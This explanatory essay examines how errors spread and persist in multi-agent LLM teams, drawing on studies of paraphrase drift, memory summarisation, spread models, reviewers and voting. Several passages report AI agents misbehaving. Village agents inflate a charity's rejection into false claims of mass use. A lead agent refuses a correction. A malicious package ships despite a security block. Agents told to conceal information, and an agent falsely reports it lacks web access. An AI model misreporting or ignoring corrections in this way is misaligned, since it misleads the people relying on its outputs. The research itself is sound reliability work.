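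The formula treats each gate as an independent chance to catch an error. The first gate caught 261 of the 346 errors, and by the formula the next two should have caught 48 of the remaining 85. They caught 5. Nearly everything they flagged was an error that the first gate had already flagged and that was still in the text. All three gates ran the same program, so if it misses a number because of how the number is written, it will probably miss it again. Multiplying the probabilities therefore overestimates how many errors the gates will catch, at least when they are copies of one another.

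The formula also makes late checks look worse than they were, because it divides by all 346 errors, including those the team had already removed. The third gate caught 10.7% of that total, so Singh and Pawar say that nearly 90% of errors are beyond recovery by the last handoff. But only 24.6% of the planted figures were still in the Writer's text, so the third gate caught a little over 40% of what was left. The same adjustment gives about 78% for the first gate and 74% for the second. These rough figures suggest that a program with the right answers catches errors almost as well in the Analyst's calculations as in raw notes, but much less well in the Writer's prose.

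### Early checks and the power to correct

Singh and Pawar sum up their result as "When you verify matters more than whether you verify." The experiment does not establish this, because the final check could not change the report. Its 58.4% was therefore bound to be close to the 60.7% for no check. In the first experiment, a very similar program flagged 67.1% of the planted errors in the final text. If an agent had then been required to correct those errors, the late check might have removed a large share of them.

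A fair test of timing would let the final check send the report back. Early gates would probably still do better, since replacing one number in the Researcher's notes is easier than rewriting a percentage and an explanation later. The study doesn't show how much better they would do.

The gates also had the advantage of reference answers, which most workplaces could not provide. Without them, a gate would usually have to find the right passage in the filings and interpret it, which is harder than matching numbers. The planted errors were also fairly large. Singh and Pawar did not test errors of less than 5%, and their gates would probably miss more of these smaller errors because they accepted any number within 2% of the reference.

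The case for checking the first handoff still holds despite these objections. Once there was a gate after the Researcher, adding the other two gates raised the share of errors caught by only 1.5 percentage points.

### What rewriting does to accurate text

In these experiments the errors came from outside. Agents can also create errors simply by rewriting accurate text several times.

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate documents into another language and back, up to 100 times. One news story began with a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a car worth £50,000. After ten rounds through Thai, the translation had a bus receiving a $50,000 fine. After 100, it had a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation. The number stayed the same while its meaning changed from a car's value to a fine and then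 to a payment, so a checker that only looked for the number in the source would have missed the error.

The damage built up much more slowly through French than through Thai, and it also occurred when the models rephrased English text without translating it. Stricter instructions reduced it, as did a lower "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. An earlier study had found that a chain of 15 agents passed on a message faithfully when told to be as accurate as possible. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) found that the meaning drifted faster without that instruction.

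Mohamed and colleagues used models that are small by current standards, with seven to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, used a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote a 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and passed it along a chain of 100 agents, asking each to share the important parts with the next. On average, 8.8 of the 26 tracked details survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 handoffs.

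Few teams have even 20 handoffs in a row, but some kinds of detail disappeared much sooner. Half of the percentages, quotations and hedges (words such as "likely" that limit a claim) were gone within one to three handoffs. Place names and sums of money lasted much longer. A false dollar amount in a team's notes will therefore tend to survive, while a remark that the figure is uncertain will tend to disappear. Ghafouri and Ferrara also found that people rated text from the end of such chains as more credible than the originals.

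The instruction explains some of the loss, because agents asked for the important parts are supposed to leave things out. The story shrank to about 50 words. The study is therefore better evidence of what agents keep when they summarise than of how accurately they can copy.

When a paraphrase drops a hedge, it presents a possibility as a fact, even if every other word stays the same. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. One radiology report gave chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding on a chest X-ray, and the model's paraphrase gave it as the cause. They then had each model paraphrase its own output repeatedly. With Claude Haiku 4.5, 20% of the medical sentences were more certain than the original after one paraphrase and 40% after five. In the scientific sentences,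 most of the change came with the first paraphrase, so a single handoff can be enough to make a claim more certain than its source.

Telling the models to keep the meaning, invent nothing and preserve the level of certainty helped only partly. Across the five models, the share of scientific paraphrases that changed the level of certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. Another model judged the paraphrases, and people agree only loosely about which of two sentences sounds more certain, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the finding that the share fell.

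Rewriting can make text less confident as well as more confident. Ghafouri and Ferrara passed along ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain, and all ten ended up moderately confident. The most certain versions became milder, which is an improvement if they were overstated, but the tentative ones became firmer without any new evidence.

### Errors from repeated editing

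Agents also pass files to one another and edit them. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including accounts, recipes and music notation. The models made edits in pairs, with the second edit meant to restore the original document. For example, a model would split a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back into one list in date order. Each edit took place in a new session, so the model had the files but no memory of its earlier work, much like an agent at a handoff.

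After 20 edits, the three strongest models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost an average of about 25% of the content. The average for all 19 models was about 50%. The models usually got through many rounds almost perfectly and then did serious damage in one, and these large failures accounted for about 80% of the total loss. A team could therefore pass a short trial and still ruin a document later.

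Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones did most of their damage by introducing errors into content they kept. These errors are probably harder to notice than deletions. If an agent deletes an expense from the accounts, the number of entries no longer matches, but if it changes the amount, the list still looks complete.

In Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the researchers explain that they designed the study as a stress test, with little human checking between steps. They say that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification and specialised tools, and that the strong models lost less than 1% on Python files. Models are also improving quickly. GPT-4o preserved 14.7% of the content after 20 edits, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, preserved 71.5%.

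### Summarised memory

An agent that works for days produces more text than it can hold in its context, so it has to summarise its own past.

Kozobarich's article *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, in the magazine Asterisk, describes how this works in the AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 agents pursue shared goals. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file. When the file gets too long, the agent summarises it and continues with the shorter version. A note such as "I checked the document thoroughly" can survive several summaries after they have dropped the details of what the agent checked and any doubts it recorded. The fabrications in the memories of HurumoAI's agents lasted in a similar way.

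One false claim in the Village went through much the same stages as Boeing's costs, although nobody had planted it. The agents built a web tool to help people find out which benefits they could claim, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite rejection, which was probably automatic. The agents recorded the reply in memory as "social proof" that the tool was useful, to be included in all future messages. By the end of the campaign they were telling other organisations that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people, and that it had cut screening time by 90%.

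This is a single story, but there is also some experimental evidence that repeated summarising does damage. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any notes. They had it note lessons from the correct solutions and update these notes after every puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles when it used its notes. When it wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. The solutions were correct in both cases, so the damage came from the repeated rewriting.

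Stronger models had the same problem in a related test where they managed their own notes. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without notes, peaked at 80% with them, then fell to 68% by step 400. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, still above its score without notes. These notes were lessons about how to solve puzzles, so factual claims might hold up better or worse.

Omission seems to be the most common error in factual memory. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) presents a system that checks each update to an agent's memory. With these checks in place, a judging model found omissions in 8.08% of updates, distorted facts in 0.14% and invented facts in 0.01%. All three rates were lower than those of the other methods compared. An omission can be serious, because the missing item may be the doubt that went with a claim.

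No later agent can recover a missing detail from the summary alone. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) gives a lower limit on the resulting errors. Suppose that a question has 1,024 equally likely answers. Picking the right one takes 10 bits of information, equivalent to the answers to 10 yes-or-no questions. If a summary holds only B bits, the chance of a wrong answer is at least (10 − B − 1) / 10, no matter how good the model is. With 4 bits, that minimum is 50%. In practice, the agent writing the summary also has to choose what to keep before it knows what anyone will ask.

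Colaco and Lahjouji found that researchers have almost never measured what happens when agents repeatedly summarise the same memory. They recommend methods that can recover what a summary left out, which requires keeping the originals. The agents in the AI Village have a searchable history of their work, but Kozobarich reports that they seldom consult the records they keep.

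## How an error spreads through the team

A false claim can only spread to agents that read it. A team's layout, meaning who reads whose work, therefore affects how far an error cascade goes. Most teams use one of three layouts or a mixture.

### Chain, star and mesh

In a chain, each agent hands its work to the next, as the researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer did in the Boeing example. Errors travel in one direction, so the writer's mistakes never reach the researcher. But an agent in a chain often has only one source for a claim, so if that source is wrong, nothing else in its context will contradict it.

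In a star-shaped team, a manager gives tasks to workers and collects the results, and the workers don't read one another's work. A worker's mistake reaches the other workers only if the manager repeats it, but a mistake by the manager can reach every worker at once.

In a mesh, all the agents read one another's messages, usually in a shared conversation. A mistake is visible to every agent straight away, but so is any correction. An agent may read the same false claim from three other agents that all got it from the same source, which can look like independent confirmation.

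### A model of how a claim spreads

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an error spreads with equations similar to those for the spread of a disease. The model follows one false claim through the team, round by round. An agent counts as having adopted the claim if its output states the claim or relies on it, for example by drawing a conclusion that would not hold without it. An agent that mentions the claim only to reject it has not adopted it.

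Each agent i has an adoption probability, s_i(t), which is the chance that it has adopted the claim at round t. The transmission rate, β, is the chance that an agent with the claim gets one particular reader to adopt it in a single round. The recovery rate, δ, is the chance that an agent with the claim drops it before the next round, whether because it forgets the claim, corrects itself or checks. The update equation is:

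s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) × s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − ∏(1 − β × s_j(t))]

The product ∏ has one term for each agent j whose output agent i reads. The first half of the equation covers the case where agent i already had the claim and kept it, and the second half covers the case where it didn't have the claim and at least one colleague passed it on. Suppose β is 0.4 and agent i reads two colleagues who have adopted the claim. Each fails to pass it on with probability 0.6, so both fail with probability 0.36, and agent i adopts the claim with probability 0.64.

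The average of all the adoption probabilities is the coverage, or the expected share of the team that has adopted the claim.

From the update equation, Xie and colleagues derive a condition for an error to grow while it is still rare:

β × ρ(A) > δ

Here A is the communication graph, a table of who reads whom, and ρ(A) is its spectral radius, which measures how strongly the links feed back on themselves. Suppose every agent starts with a positive number and, each round, replaces it with the sum of the numbers of the agents it reads. The spectral radius is the average factor by which the numbers grow per round in the long run.

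In a star with a manager and four workers, the manager reads all the workers and each worker reads only the manager. If the manager starts with 2 and each worker with 1, and each agent's new number is the sum of the numbers it reads, the manager gets 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 and each worker gets 2. Every number doubles, so the spectral radius is 2. For a star, it is the square root of the number of workers, so with nine workers it would be 3. An error in the four-worker star will grow at first if 2β is greater than δ, where β is the transmission rate and δ is the rate at which agents drop the claim. If agents drop the claim 10% of the time in each round, the error will grow at first at any transmission rate above 5%.

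### Why the condition fails for a chain

Suppose each agent in a chain of five starts with a 1. The first agent reads nobody, so its number becomes 0 after one round. The second reads only the first, so its number becomes 0 after two rounds, and after five rounds all the numbers are 0. The spectral radius is therefore 0, and so is β × ρ(A). According to the condition, an error in a chain should never grow.

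Xie and colleagues measured how errors spread in teams of five agents over five rounds, then chose the values of β and δ that best matched the results. They built the chain with links only from each agent to the next, so its spectral radius was 0, but the error still reached 92% of the team.

| Layout | Spectral radius | Fitted β | Fitted δ | β × ρ(A) | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star, two-way links | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 1.34 | 100% |
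| Chain, one-way links | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |
| Mesh | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98% |

The condition fails because it concerns long-run growth, which requires loops. In a chain, the error can only move forward, so it eventually stops spreading, but by then it may have reached every agent. With a transmission rate of 0.92, it gets through all four handoffs at the first attempt about 72% of the time (0.92⁴). The full update equation works well for the chain, giving about 93% coverage after four rounds with the fitted values and the error starting at the first agent.

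In another version of the chain, each pair of neighbours had a 30% chance of a link back. Any such link raises the spectral radius to at least 1, but final coverage was 82%, lower than in the strict chain.

For a team with loops, the condition can indicate whether a rare error will tend to grow or die out. It can't predict how many agents will end up with the error, and it isn't useful for a one-way chain, the structure many role-based teams use. The experiment hardly tests the condition for the star and the mesh, because recovery rates there were so close to zero that almost any error would have met it. Xie and colleagues call the condition a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

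The "error" in this experiment was a random, meaningless codeword, and the researchers counted an agent as having adopted it if the exact codeword appeared in its output. The fitted β therefore measures how readily agents copy something they have no reason to doubt. They might pass on a claim less often if they could recognise it as false. The equation's close fit to the measurements is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers adjusted two numbers to match only four points on each curve. They also started each calculation with all five agents equally likely to have the codeword, although only one agent had it at the start of the experiment.

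### An outdated notice in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues then ran a more realistic test, with no attacker, in six open-source frameworks. They used teams of three or four agents and put an error in the instructions of the entry agent, which acts first. The error was a plausible but outdated notice about a data source that had moved.

In five of the six frameworks (MetaGPT, CrewAI, LangGraph, AutoGen and CAMEL), every agent had adopted the notice by the end. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% of agents had. In the chains, the notice spread one agent at a time. In the stars, coverage jumped once the manager had adopted the notice, and in the meshes the notice reached nearly every agent within three steps.

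Some of these teams had a reviewer or quality-assurance agent, which also adopted the notice. In the MetaGPT team, for example, the reviewer read the requirements, the design and the code, all produced by agents earlier in the chain. Presumably nothing in those documents showed that the notice was out of date.

However, the entry agent had every reason to treat the notice as true, because the notice was in its instructions and agents should follow their instructions. This is more like a company forgetting to update a setup file than an agent misreading a document. In a separate test, the researchers inserted a plainly worded false claim as an ordinary message, and it rarely reached the finished product. The main exception was MetaGPT on mathematics problems, where the claim reached the finished product in 46.7% of runs. The 100% results therefore show how far an error can spread once a team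 takes it as given, but not how often ordinary mistakes spread.

Xie and colleagues also compared starting points for the error in the two frameworks with a star layout, LangGraph and CrewAI. An error planted at the manager reached 100% in both, while one planted at a worker reached only 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. One agent is 25% of a team of four, so if these figures are average coverage, the error often failed to appear even in that worker's own output.

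The model predicts the direction of this difference correctly but underestimates its size. In a star of four agents, the method used above to find the spectral radius gives the manager a value about 1.7 times each worker's, so an error that starts with the manager should spread about 1.7 times as strongly at first. The measured differences were about tenfold in LangGraph and sixfold in CrewAI. One possible reason is that the model gives every link the same transmission rate, whereas a manager may be less willing to accept a worker's claim than a worker is to accept the manager's. In the example of the product page with 12,000 clinics, the error began with the manager, the worst starting point in a star.

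Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct with time, because later work builds on them. When they intervened at step 2, the team had produced an average of 1.0 round of affected work. The average was 2.9 rounds at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. A late correction therefore has more to undo, and the error is also harder to notice by then. But affected work would accumulate in almost any team where an error persists, and these figures don't measure whether late corrections were less likely to succeed. Their remedy is a layer of software that tracks each claim through the team's messages.

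### When errors shrink along the chain

Errors can also become rarer as work moves down a chain. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. They planted no errors. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote a revised answer. The researchers split every answer into single claims and checked them using a list of reference facts and a judging model. They gave each answer a hallucination score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means its claims have less support.

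In chains of three, the score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. In chains of two, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345. But factual accuracy also fell slightly in chains of three, from 0.789 to 0.769, which is odd if the agents were only correcting mistakes. What happened to individual claims at each handoff helps explain this drop.

| What the next agent did with the claim | Share of claims |
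|---|---|
| Corrected an error | 35.2% |
| Kept an error | 21.3% |
| Weakened an error | 19.4% |
| Deleted the claim | 11.4% |
| Made an error worse | 7.3% |
| Distorted or removed a true claim | 3.8% |
| Changed the meaning in some other way | 1.6% |

The agents corrected many errors, but they also cut or damaged some true claims. The scoring may have rewarded this, because it penalises claims that don't resemble any reference fact. A true detail missing from the reference facts can therefore lower an answer's score, and a blander answer will tend to score better. A single model that retrieved documents before answering had a worse hallucination score than the chains of three (0.352) but was more accurate (0.815).

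Jamshidi and colleagues rank LLaMA-3-70B as the most reliable of their three models, with an average hallucination score of 0.272, ahead of DeepSeek-V3 at 0.349 and GPT-5.3 at 0.418. But LLaMA's average is the same as the third agent's score in the chain, and GPT-5.3's is the same as the first agent's average. The ranking therefore can't distinguish a model's reliability from the effect of its position in the chain.

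Chains that used all three models in different orders allow a fairer comparison. Final scores were 0.263 and 0.271 for chains ending with LLaMA, 0.286 and 0.304 for those ending with DeepSeek-V3, and 0.326 and 0.338 for those ending with GPT-5.3. Accuracy also rose, from about 0.77 with LLaMA last to 0.79 with GPT-5.3 last. GPT-5.3 seems to have kept more content than LLaMA, both true and unsupported.

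These results are compatible with the spread of the outdated notice. Language models are trained on a lot of text about photosynthesis, so a later agent can correct an earlier one without looking anything up. That training could not show whether a particular team's data source had moved, or how many clinics use a company's software. An average can also fall while particular errors survive. Across all handoffs in these chains, more than a quarter of the claims were errors that the next agent kept or made worse.

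### Planted faults and second routes

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) planted 15 kinds of fault in three systems. MetaGPT's agents wrote code in a chain. Table-Critic answered questions about tables and had a judge that could send an answer back for revision. In CAMEL, two agents worked together to shop online. For each kind of fault, the researchers took the tasks that a system had solved without the fault and measured how many it still solved with it.

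Jia and colleagues tested one type of fault by having a language model rewrite an agent's output, replacing true facts with plausible false ones, deleting hedges or inventing steps in the reasoning. With this fault, MetaGPT solved 45.3% of its tasks using GPT-5 and 23.3% using DeepSeek-V3. They explain the difference by saying that GPT-5 compared the information it received with the original task description, which was available in MetaGPT's shared pool of messages. CAMEL has no such pool, and the stronger model helped little there.

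Plans that no agent could carry out also hurt MetaGPT, which solved 55.9% of its tasks with GPT-5 and 43.8% with DeepSeek-V3. Table-Critic solved more than 89% with either model. Jia and colleagues credit Table-Critic's loop, which lets the judge catch a bad plan and have it revised. However, the systems did different kinds of work, and a faulty plan for a program may be harder to repair than one for reading a table, so the loop may not explain the whole gap.

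The loop also works only if the judge objects. In another test, the researchers told the judge to trust every answer without checking, then planted errors in the answers. Table-Critic solved 6.3% of its tasks with GPT-5 but 70.6% with DeepSeek-V3, because DeepSeek-V3, the weaker model, often did not follow the instruction and questioned the answers anyway.

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared team layouts on the same tasks. In more than 29,000 runs, the researchers dropped, delayed, shortened or altered messages between agents, or resent old ones. One layout was a chain of a planner, a worker, a verifier and an agent that made the final decision. A second added a direct link from the worker to the final agent, and a third had a supervisor in charge of a worker. With these disruptions, the chain succeeded in 3.3% of runs, the supervised team in 3.2%, and the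 team with the extra link in 53.0%.

The extra link helped only if the fault came after the two routes had split. It raised the success rate over the chain's by 66.5 percentage points when the worker's findings went missing on the way to the verifier, and by 42.3 points when they arrived altered. When the fault came before the worker had finished its findings, the difference was less than one point, because both routes depended on the same missing or faulty material. For the same reason, a second copy of the brief with 12,000 clinics would not have helped the engineer.

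Changing the model did much less than changing the layout. It rescued 0.2% to 4.5% of the failed runs, whereas adding the extra link or replacing the supervised team with that layout rescued 19.3% to 27.0%. These failures came from faults in delivery, though, rather than mistakes by the agents. A run could also fail because it lacked the required evidence, even if its answer was right, so the very low success rates probably don't apply to ordinary errors.

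The fault most like an ordinary factual error was a readable message with part of its content missing. In 76.2% of the failures this caused, the team carried on with no immediate sign of trouble, compared with 20.7% for all faults. In one run, the verifier accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence.

A successful run can hide the same problem. In a smaller follow-up by Zhou and colleagues, the team with the extra link completed every disrupted run, but an agent accepted faulty evidence in 97.2% of them. The extra link let the team work around the error without removing it.

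### Errors in group discussion

Some teams debate a question for one or more rounds before settling on an answer. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 such debates and studied the 3,211 that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer.

They found a failure to recover from an error in 94.9% of these debates. This is close to true by definition, since a group that recovered fully would not have ended up wrong. Their comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative, because the model that labelled the errors in those debates was not told how they had ended. The successful groups also made mistakes, but they were much better at correcting them. Of their debates, 91.2% contained at least one error, and reasoning errors were as common as in the failed debates, at 35%. But the agents agreed too early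 in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones, and they stuck to a wrong framing of the question in 60% of the failed debates and 8% of the successful ones.

The turning point was often the second round, when agents first saw one another's answers. Mistakes by single agents became less common, and premature agreement became more common. After agreeing too early, agents were about 2.8 times as likely as in comparable debates to later ignore a tool's result, although this happened in only 11.6% of cases.

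The initial majority usually prevailed. When most agents started out wrong, the group reached the right answer only about a third of the time. When most started out right, it ended up wrong about 9% of the time. But on medical questions, groups that started with a wrong majority recovered in about 60% of cases. Across all subjects, a correct minority changed the outcome in 5.8% of debates and failed to in 13.5%.

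These debates used open models, some of them small, and the agents mostly exchanged answers and arguments. Teams that pass documents down a chain may fail differently. Still, Pitre and colleagues tested several changes that developers of role-based teams might try. Giving the agents explicit roles had no detectable effect on the failure rate, and neither increasing the team from three agents to seven nor adding a hierarchy reduced it significantly. Letting the agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that required combining several facts.

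## Why a reviewer or a vote may not catch the error

In the debates Pitre and colleagues studied, access to documents helped far more than extra agents did. Many teams still rely on extra agents to catch mistakes, either by adding a reviewer that reads the work before it goes out or by having several agents answer the same question and vote.

A reviewer can fail to stop a false claim for at least four reasons. In the product page example, it might not have the fact sheet it needs to check the figure of 12,000 clinics. It might have the fact sheet but check only whether the page is clear and complete. If it judges a claim from memory, it might make the same mistake as the writer, especially if both run on the same model. Or it might notice the error and report it to an agent that doesn't act on it.

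These problems need different remedies. Even a perfect reviewer, for example, is useless if the page goes live regardless of the verdict.

### Repairs and damage

A reviewer that rewrites what it reads can also turn correct statements into false ones. Let e be the error rate before the review, r the repair rate (the share of wrong items that the reviewer corrects) and h the harm rate (the share of correct items that it spoils). The error rate after the review is:

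e(1 − r) + (1 − e)h

Suppose a long report contains 1,000 figures and 100 of them are wrong, so e is 10%. A reviewer with a repair rate of 50% corrects 50 of them. If it also spoils 3% of the 900 correct figures, it adds 27 new errors, and the report ends up with 77, or 7.7%. If it spoils 6%, it adds 54, and the report ends up with 104 errors, or 10.4%, slightly more than before the review.

The reviewer breaks even when h, the share of correct figures it spoils, equals er / (1 − e), where e is the share of figures that were wrong before review and r is the share of those it repairs. In this example, the limit is about 5.6%. It is lower when the writer makes fewer errors. If only 2% of the figures are wrong before review, the same reviewer does more harm than good once it spoils about 1% of the correct ones. The limit is also low when the reviewer can repair very little, perhaps because it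 lacks the source. With 10% of the figures wrong and a repair rate of 10%, it is 1.1%.

A reviewer that can only approve or reject can still cause an error by rejecting a correct figure, which the writer may then replace with a wrong one.

### Barrak's teams of three

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) measured repairs and harm in teams of three agents. A planner proposed an answer, an executor answered after seeing it, and a critic saw both answers and gave the final one. Barrak compared every answer with the answer key. An agent made a repair if it replaced the previous agent's wrong answer with a right one, and did harm if it replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

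The study used GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 2.5 Pro in eight combinations. The 673 multiple-choice questions came from PythonIO (programming), LogiQA (logic) and AGIEval (exam questions).

Each team was tested in two versions. In the simple version, an agent passed on only the question and a one-letter answer. In the structured version, the agents had distinct roles and a set format for handoffs, and the software recorded each step. The structured version did much better in some cases: a team of three Claude agents went from 61.4% to 97.6% on PythonIO, and a team of three GPT-4o agents went from 57.4% to 77.2% on AGIEval. On LogiQA it made little difference, with changes between −0.1 and +3.8 points in Barrak's table, though the text gives the 3.8-point gain as 7.0. Two of the eight teams did slightly worse with the structured version on AGIEval, and one did slightly worse on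 PythonIO.

Barrak credits the structured handoffs, but the planners' scores suggest another explanation for much of the gain.

| Test and model | Model alone | As planner in structured teams | Three agents, simple | Three agents, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PythonIO, GPT-4o | 69.3% | 89.0% | 73.2% | 89.0% |
| PythonIO, Claude | 53.5% | 96.1% | 61.4% | 97.6% |
| PythonIO, Gemini | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
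| AGIEval, GPT-4o | 43.7% | 59.5% | 57.4% | 77.2% |
| AGIEval, Claude | 58.2% | 86.6% | 89.0% | 89.7% |
| AGIEval, Gemini | 92.4% | 92.6% | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| LogiQA, GPT-4o | 67.5% | 71.4% | 71.5% | 71.4% |
| LogiQA, Claude | 79.5% | 78.0% | 79.6% | 79.5% |
| LogiQA, Gemini | 84.5% | 84.8% | 81.3% | 85.2% |

On PythonIO, Claude scored 53.5% alone and 96.1% as planner, although the planner goes first and has no other agent's work to read. Most of the improvement was therefore there before the first handoff, and probably came from the prompt or the answer format. The clearest sign of useful review is GPT-4o on AGIEval, where the executor and critic added about 18 points to the planner's score. (The planner scores are averages over every structured team with that model in first place, so small differences mean little.)

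Barrak also gives repair and harm rates for each model and role. Claude repaired 10.0% and harmed 0.25% as executor, and repaired 3.0% and harmed 1.9% as critic. These rates seem to be shares of all questions, so they are not the r and h of the formula. GPT-4o planners were wrong on about 40% of AGIEval, yet the team with GPT-4o as planner, Claude as executor and Gemini as critic was wrong on only 9%. The error rate could not have fallen that far if Claude had corrected only 10% of the errors it received and Gemini only 2.7%. As shares of all questions, the rates mean that every model repaired more answers than it harmed in both roles, with a net gain of between 1 and 10 percentage points.

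Conditions in these tests favored reviewers, because the questions came without source documents and a critic could solve each one again from scratch. But a critic can't use reasoning alone to find out how many clinics use a company's software.

### Checks that miss the facts

A reviewer that has the source may still check the text only superficially, as many of the verifying agents in the MAST study did, and badly wrong text can pass such a check. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on questions written and checked by lawyers and law students. When the models answered in their own words, none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness. Relevance and correctness were negatively correlated (−0.46), so an answer's relevance was no sign that it was right. Only about half of the legal provisions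 they cited were correct, and the rest were the wrong provision or did not exist. A reviewer that checks only whether an answer addresses the question and cites a law would approve many of these answers.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that diagnose faults in computer systems and sorted their failures into the MAST categories. Incorrect verification differed more between failed and successful runs than any other failure mode.

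| Model | Failed runs with incorrect verification | Successful runs with incorrect verification |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

By comparison, Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of its failed runs and 59% of its successful ones. But the agents in this study worked alone and checked their own conclusions, so the results may not apply to separate reviewers. Incorrect verification is also partly linked to failure by definition, because an agent that checks a wrong diagnosis and then submits it has verified it incorrectly. Half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs also contained incorrect verification, so a good result is weak evidence that an agent checked its work properly.

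Jha and colleagues also found that the agents much more often failed to fetch the evidence that would have led to the right diagnosis than ignored it. They rarely ignored it once they had it.

### Agreement without a check

An agent can also treat another agent's report of the evidence as if it were the evidence. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* covers more than 2,500 runs with recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The agents worked for different people or organisations, and each had its own files and tools. The paper reports no case of an agent fetching a document again or repeating a query to check another agent's factual claim, although some agents redid calculations.

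In one run, a coordinator agent had to report the winner of the 2026 football World Cup. Other agents on its team sent it quotations from news sites, and it filed the answer with the comment "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the sites. The answer was right and the quotations were genuine, but the coordinator had relied entirely on the other agents' reports.

In another run on the same question, the team scored zero. Only one agent could reach the web. After its built-in tool rejected two requests, that agent told the agent responsible for the answer that it had no web access. It could have fetched the page with a typed command, as a different agent did to find the answer in a similar run.

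### Errors that agents noticed and left

In the same study, some agents found a problem and then acted as if they hadn't. A shopping agent wanted eight tents. The merchant had 40 in stock, but its agent said most of the eight would have to wait for a factory delivery in 18 days. The shopping agent pointed out that this conflicted with the merchant's public shipping board. The merchant's agent did not change its claim, and the shopping agent gave up and recorded that it had bought nothing.

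In a simulated security incident, an analyst agent told the lead that the isolated machine was the wrong one and named the right one, but the lead refused to switch. In a software release, a security agent marked a malicious package "BLOCK", but the release engineer shipped it anyway. The system had no mechanism for the security agent's message to stop the release.

The researchers secretly told some of these agents to conceal something, which is unlikely in an ordinary company team. They also relied partly on automatic labelling and make no claims about how often each failure happens. The study is therefore better evidence that recent models can fail in these ways than that they usually do. Checks did happen when the software ran them itself, for example when a program compared two sets of results and returned "FAIL" because they differed.

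### Three verifiers and an unsolved problem

*VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system that tried to prove a result in coding theory, an open problem at the time. Each attempt needed approval from three verifiers, running on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Twelve attempts reached the verifiers, and none received all three approvals.

In 10 of the 12 cases, approval was impossible because the Claude verifier had returned an error or a response that the software could not read. The software recorded this as "not approved" and the runs finished normally, so an operator could not tell these faults from mathematical objections. Xu and colleagues recommend recording a missing verdict separately from a rejection.

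Three times, Gemini approved an attempt that GPT-5.4 rejected. With Gemini as the only verifier, the system would have reported three solutions. No expert judged these attempts, and the sample was only 12 cases, but one of the two verifiers must have been wrong each time. Xu and colleagues conclude that using different models protected the system, but they acknowledge that a second opinion from the same model might have helped, which they did not test.

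The software collected useful results from proofs and reviews in a library for later agents, and it sometimes stored a verifier's objection as a result. When one verifier pointed out that an equation in a proof gave 4/9 and not 5/8, the software stored this as a mathematical result, without the failed proof it referred to. Of the 93 results added to the library, 24 came from reviews of rejected attempts, and 174 of the 1,469 answers that agents received from the library cited at least one of those 24. A correction can mislead when it is separated from the error it corrects, but these statements were not necessarily false, and Xu and colleagues did not measure whether they misled any agent.

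### What a vote can fix

Voting works well against random slips. Suppose five agents answer the same question, each is wrong 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, meaning that one agent's error doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is wrong only if at least three agents are wrong. The probability of that is:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12%

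The three terms cover three, four and five wrong agents. There are 10 ways to choose which three are wrong and 5 ways to choose which four. The team would do even better if the wrong agents gave different wrong answers, because the correct answer could then win with only two votes.

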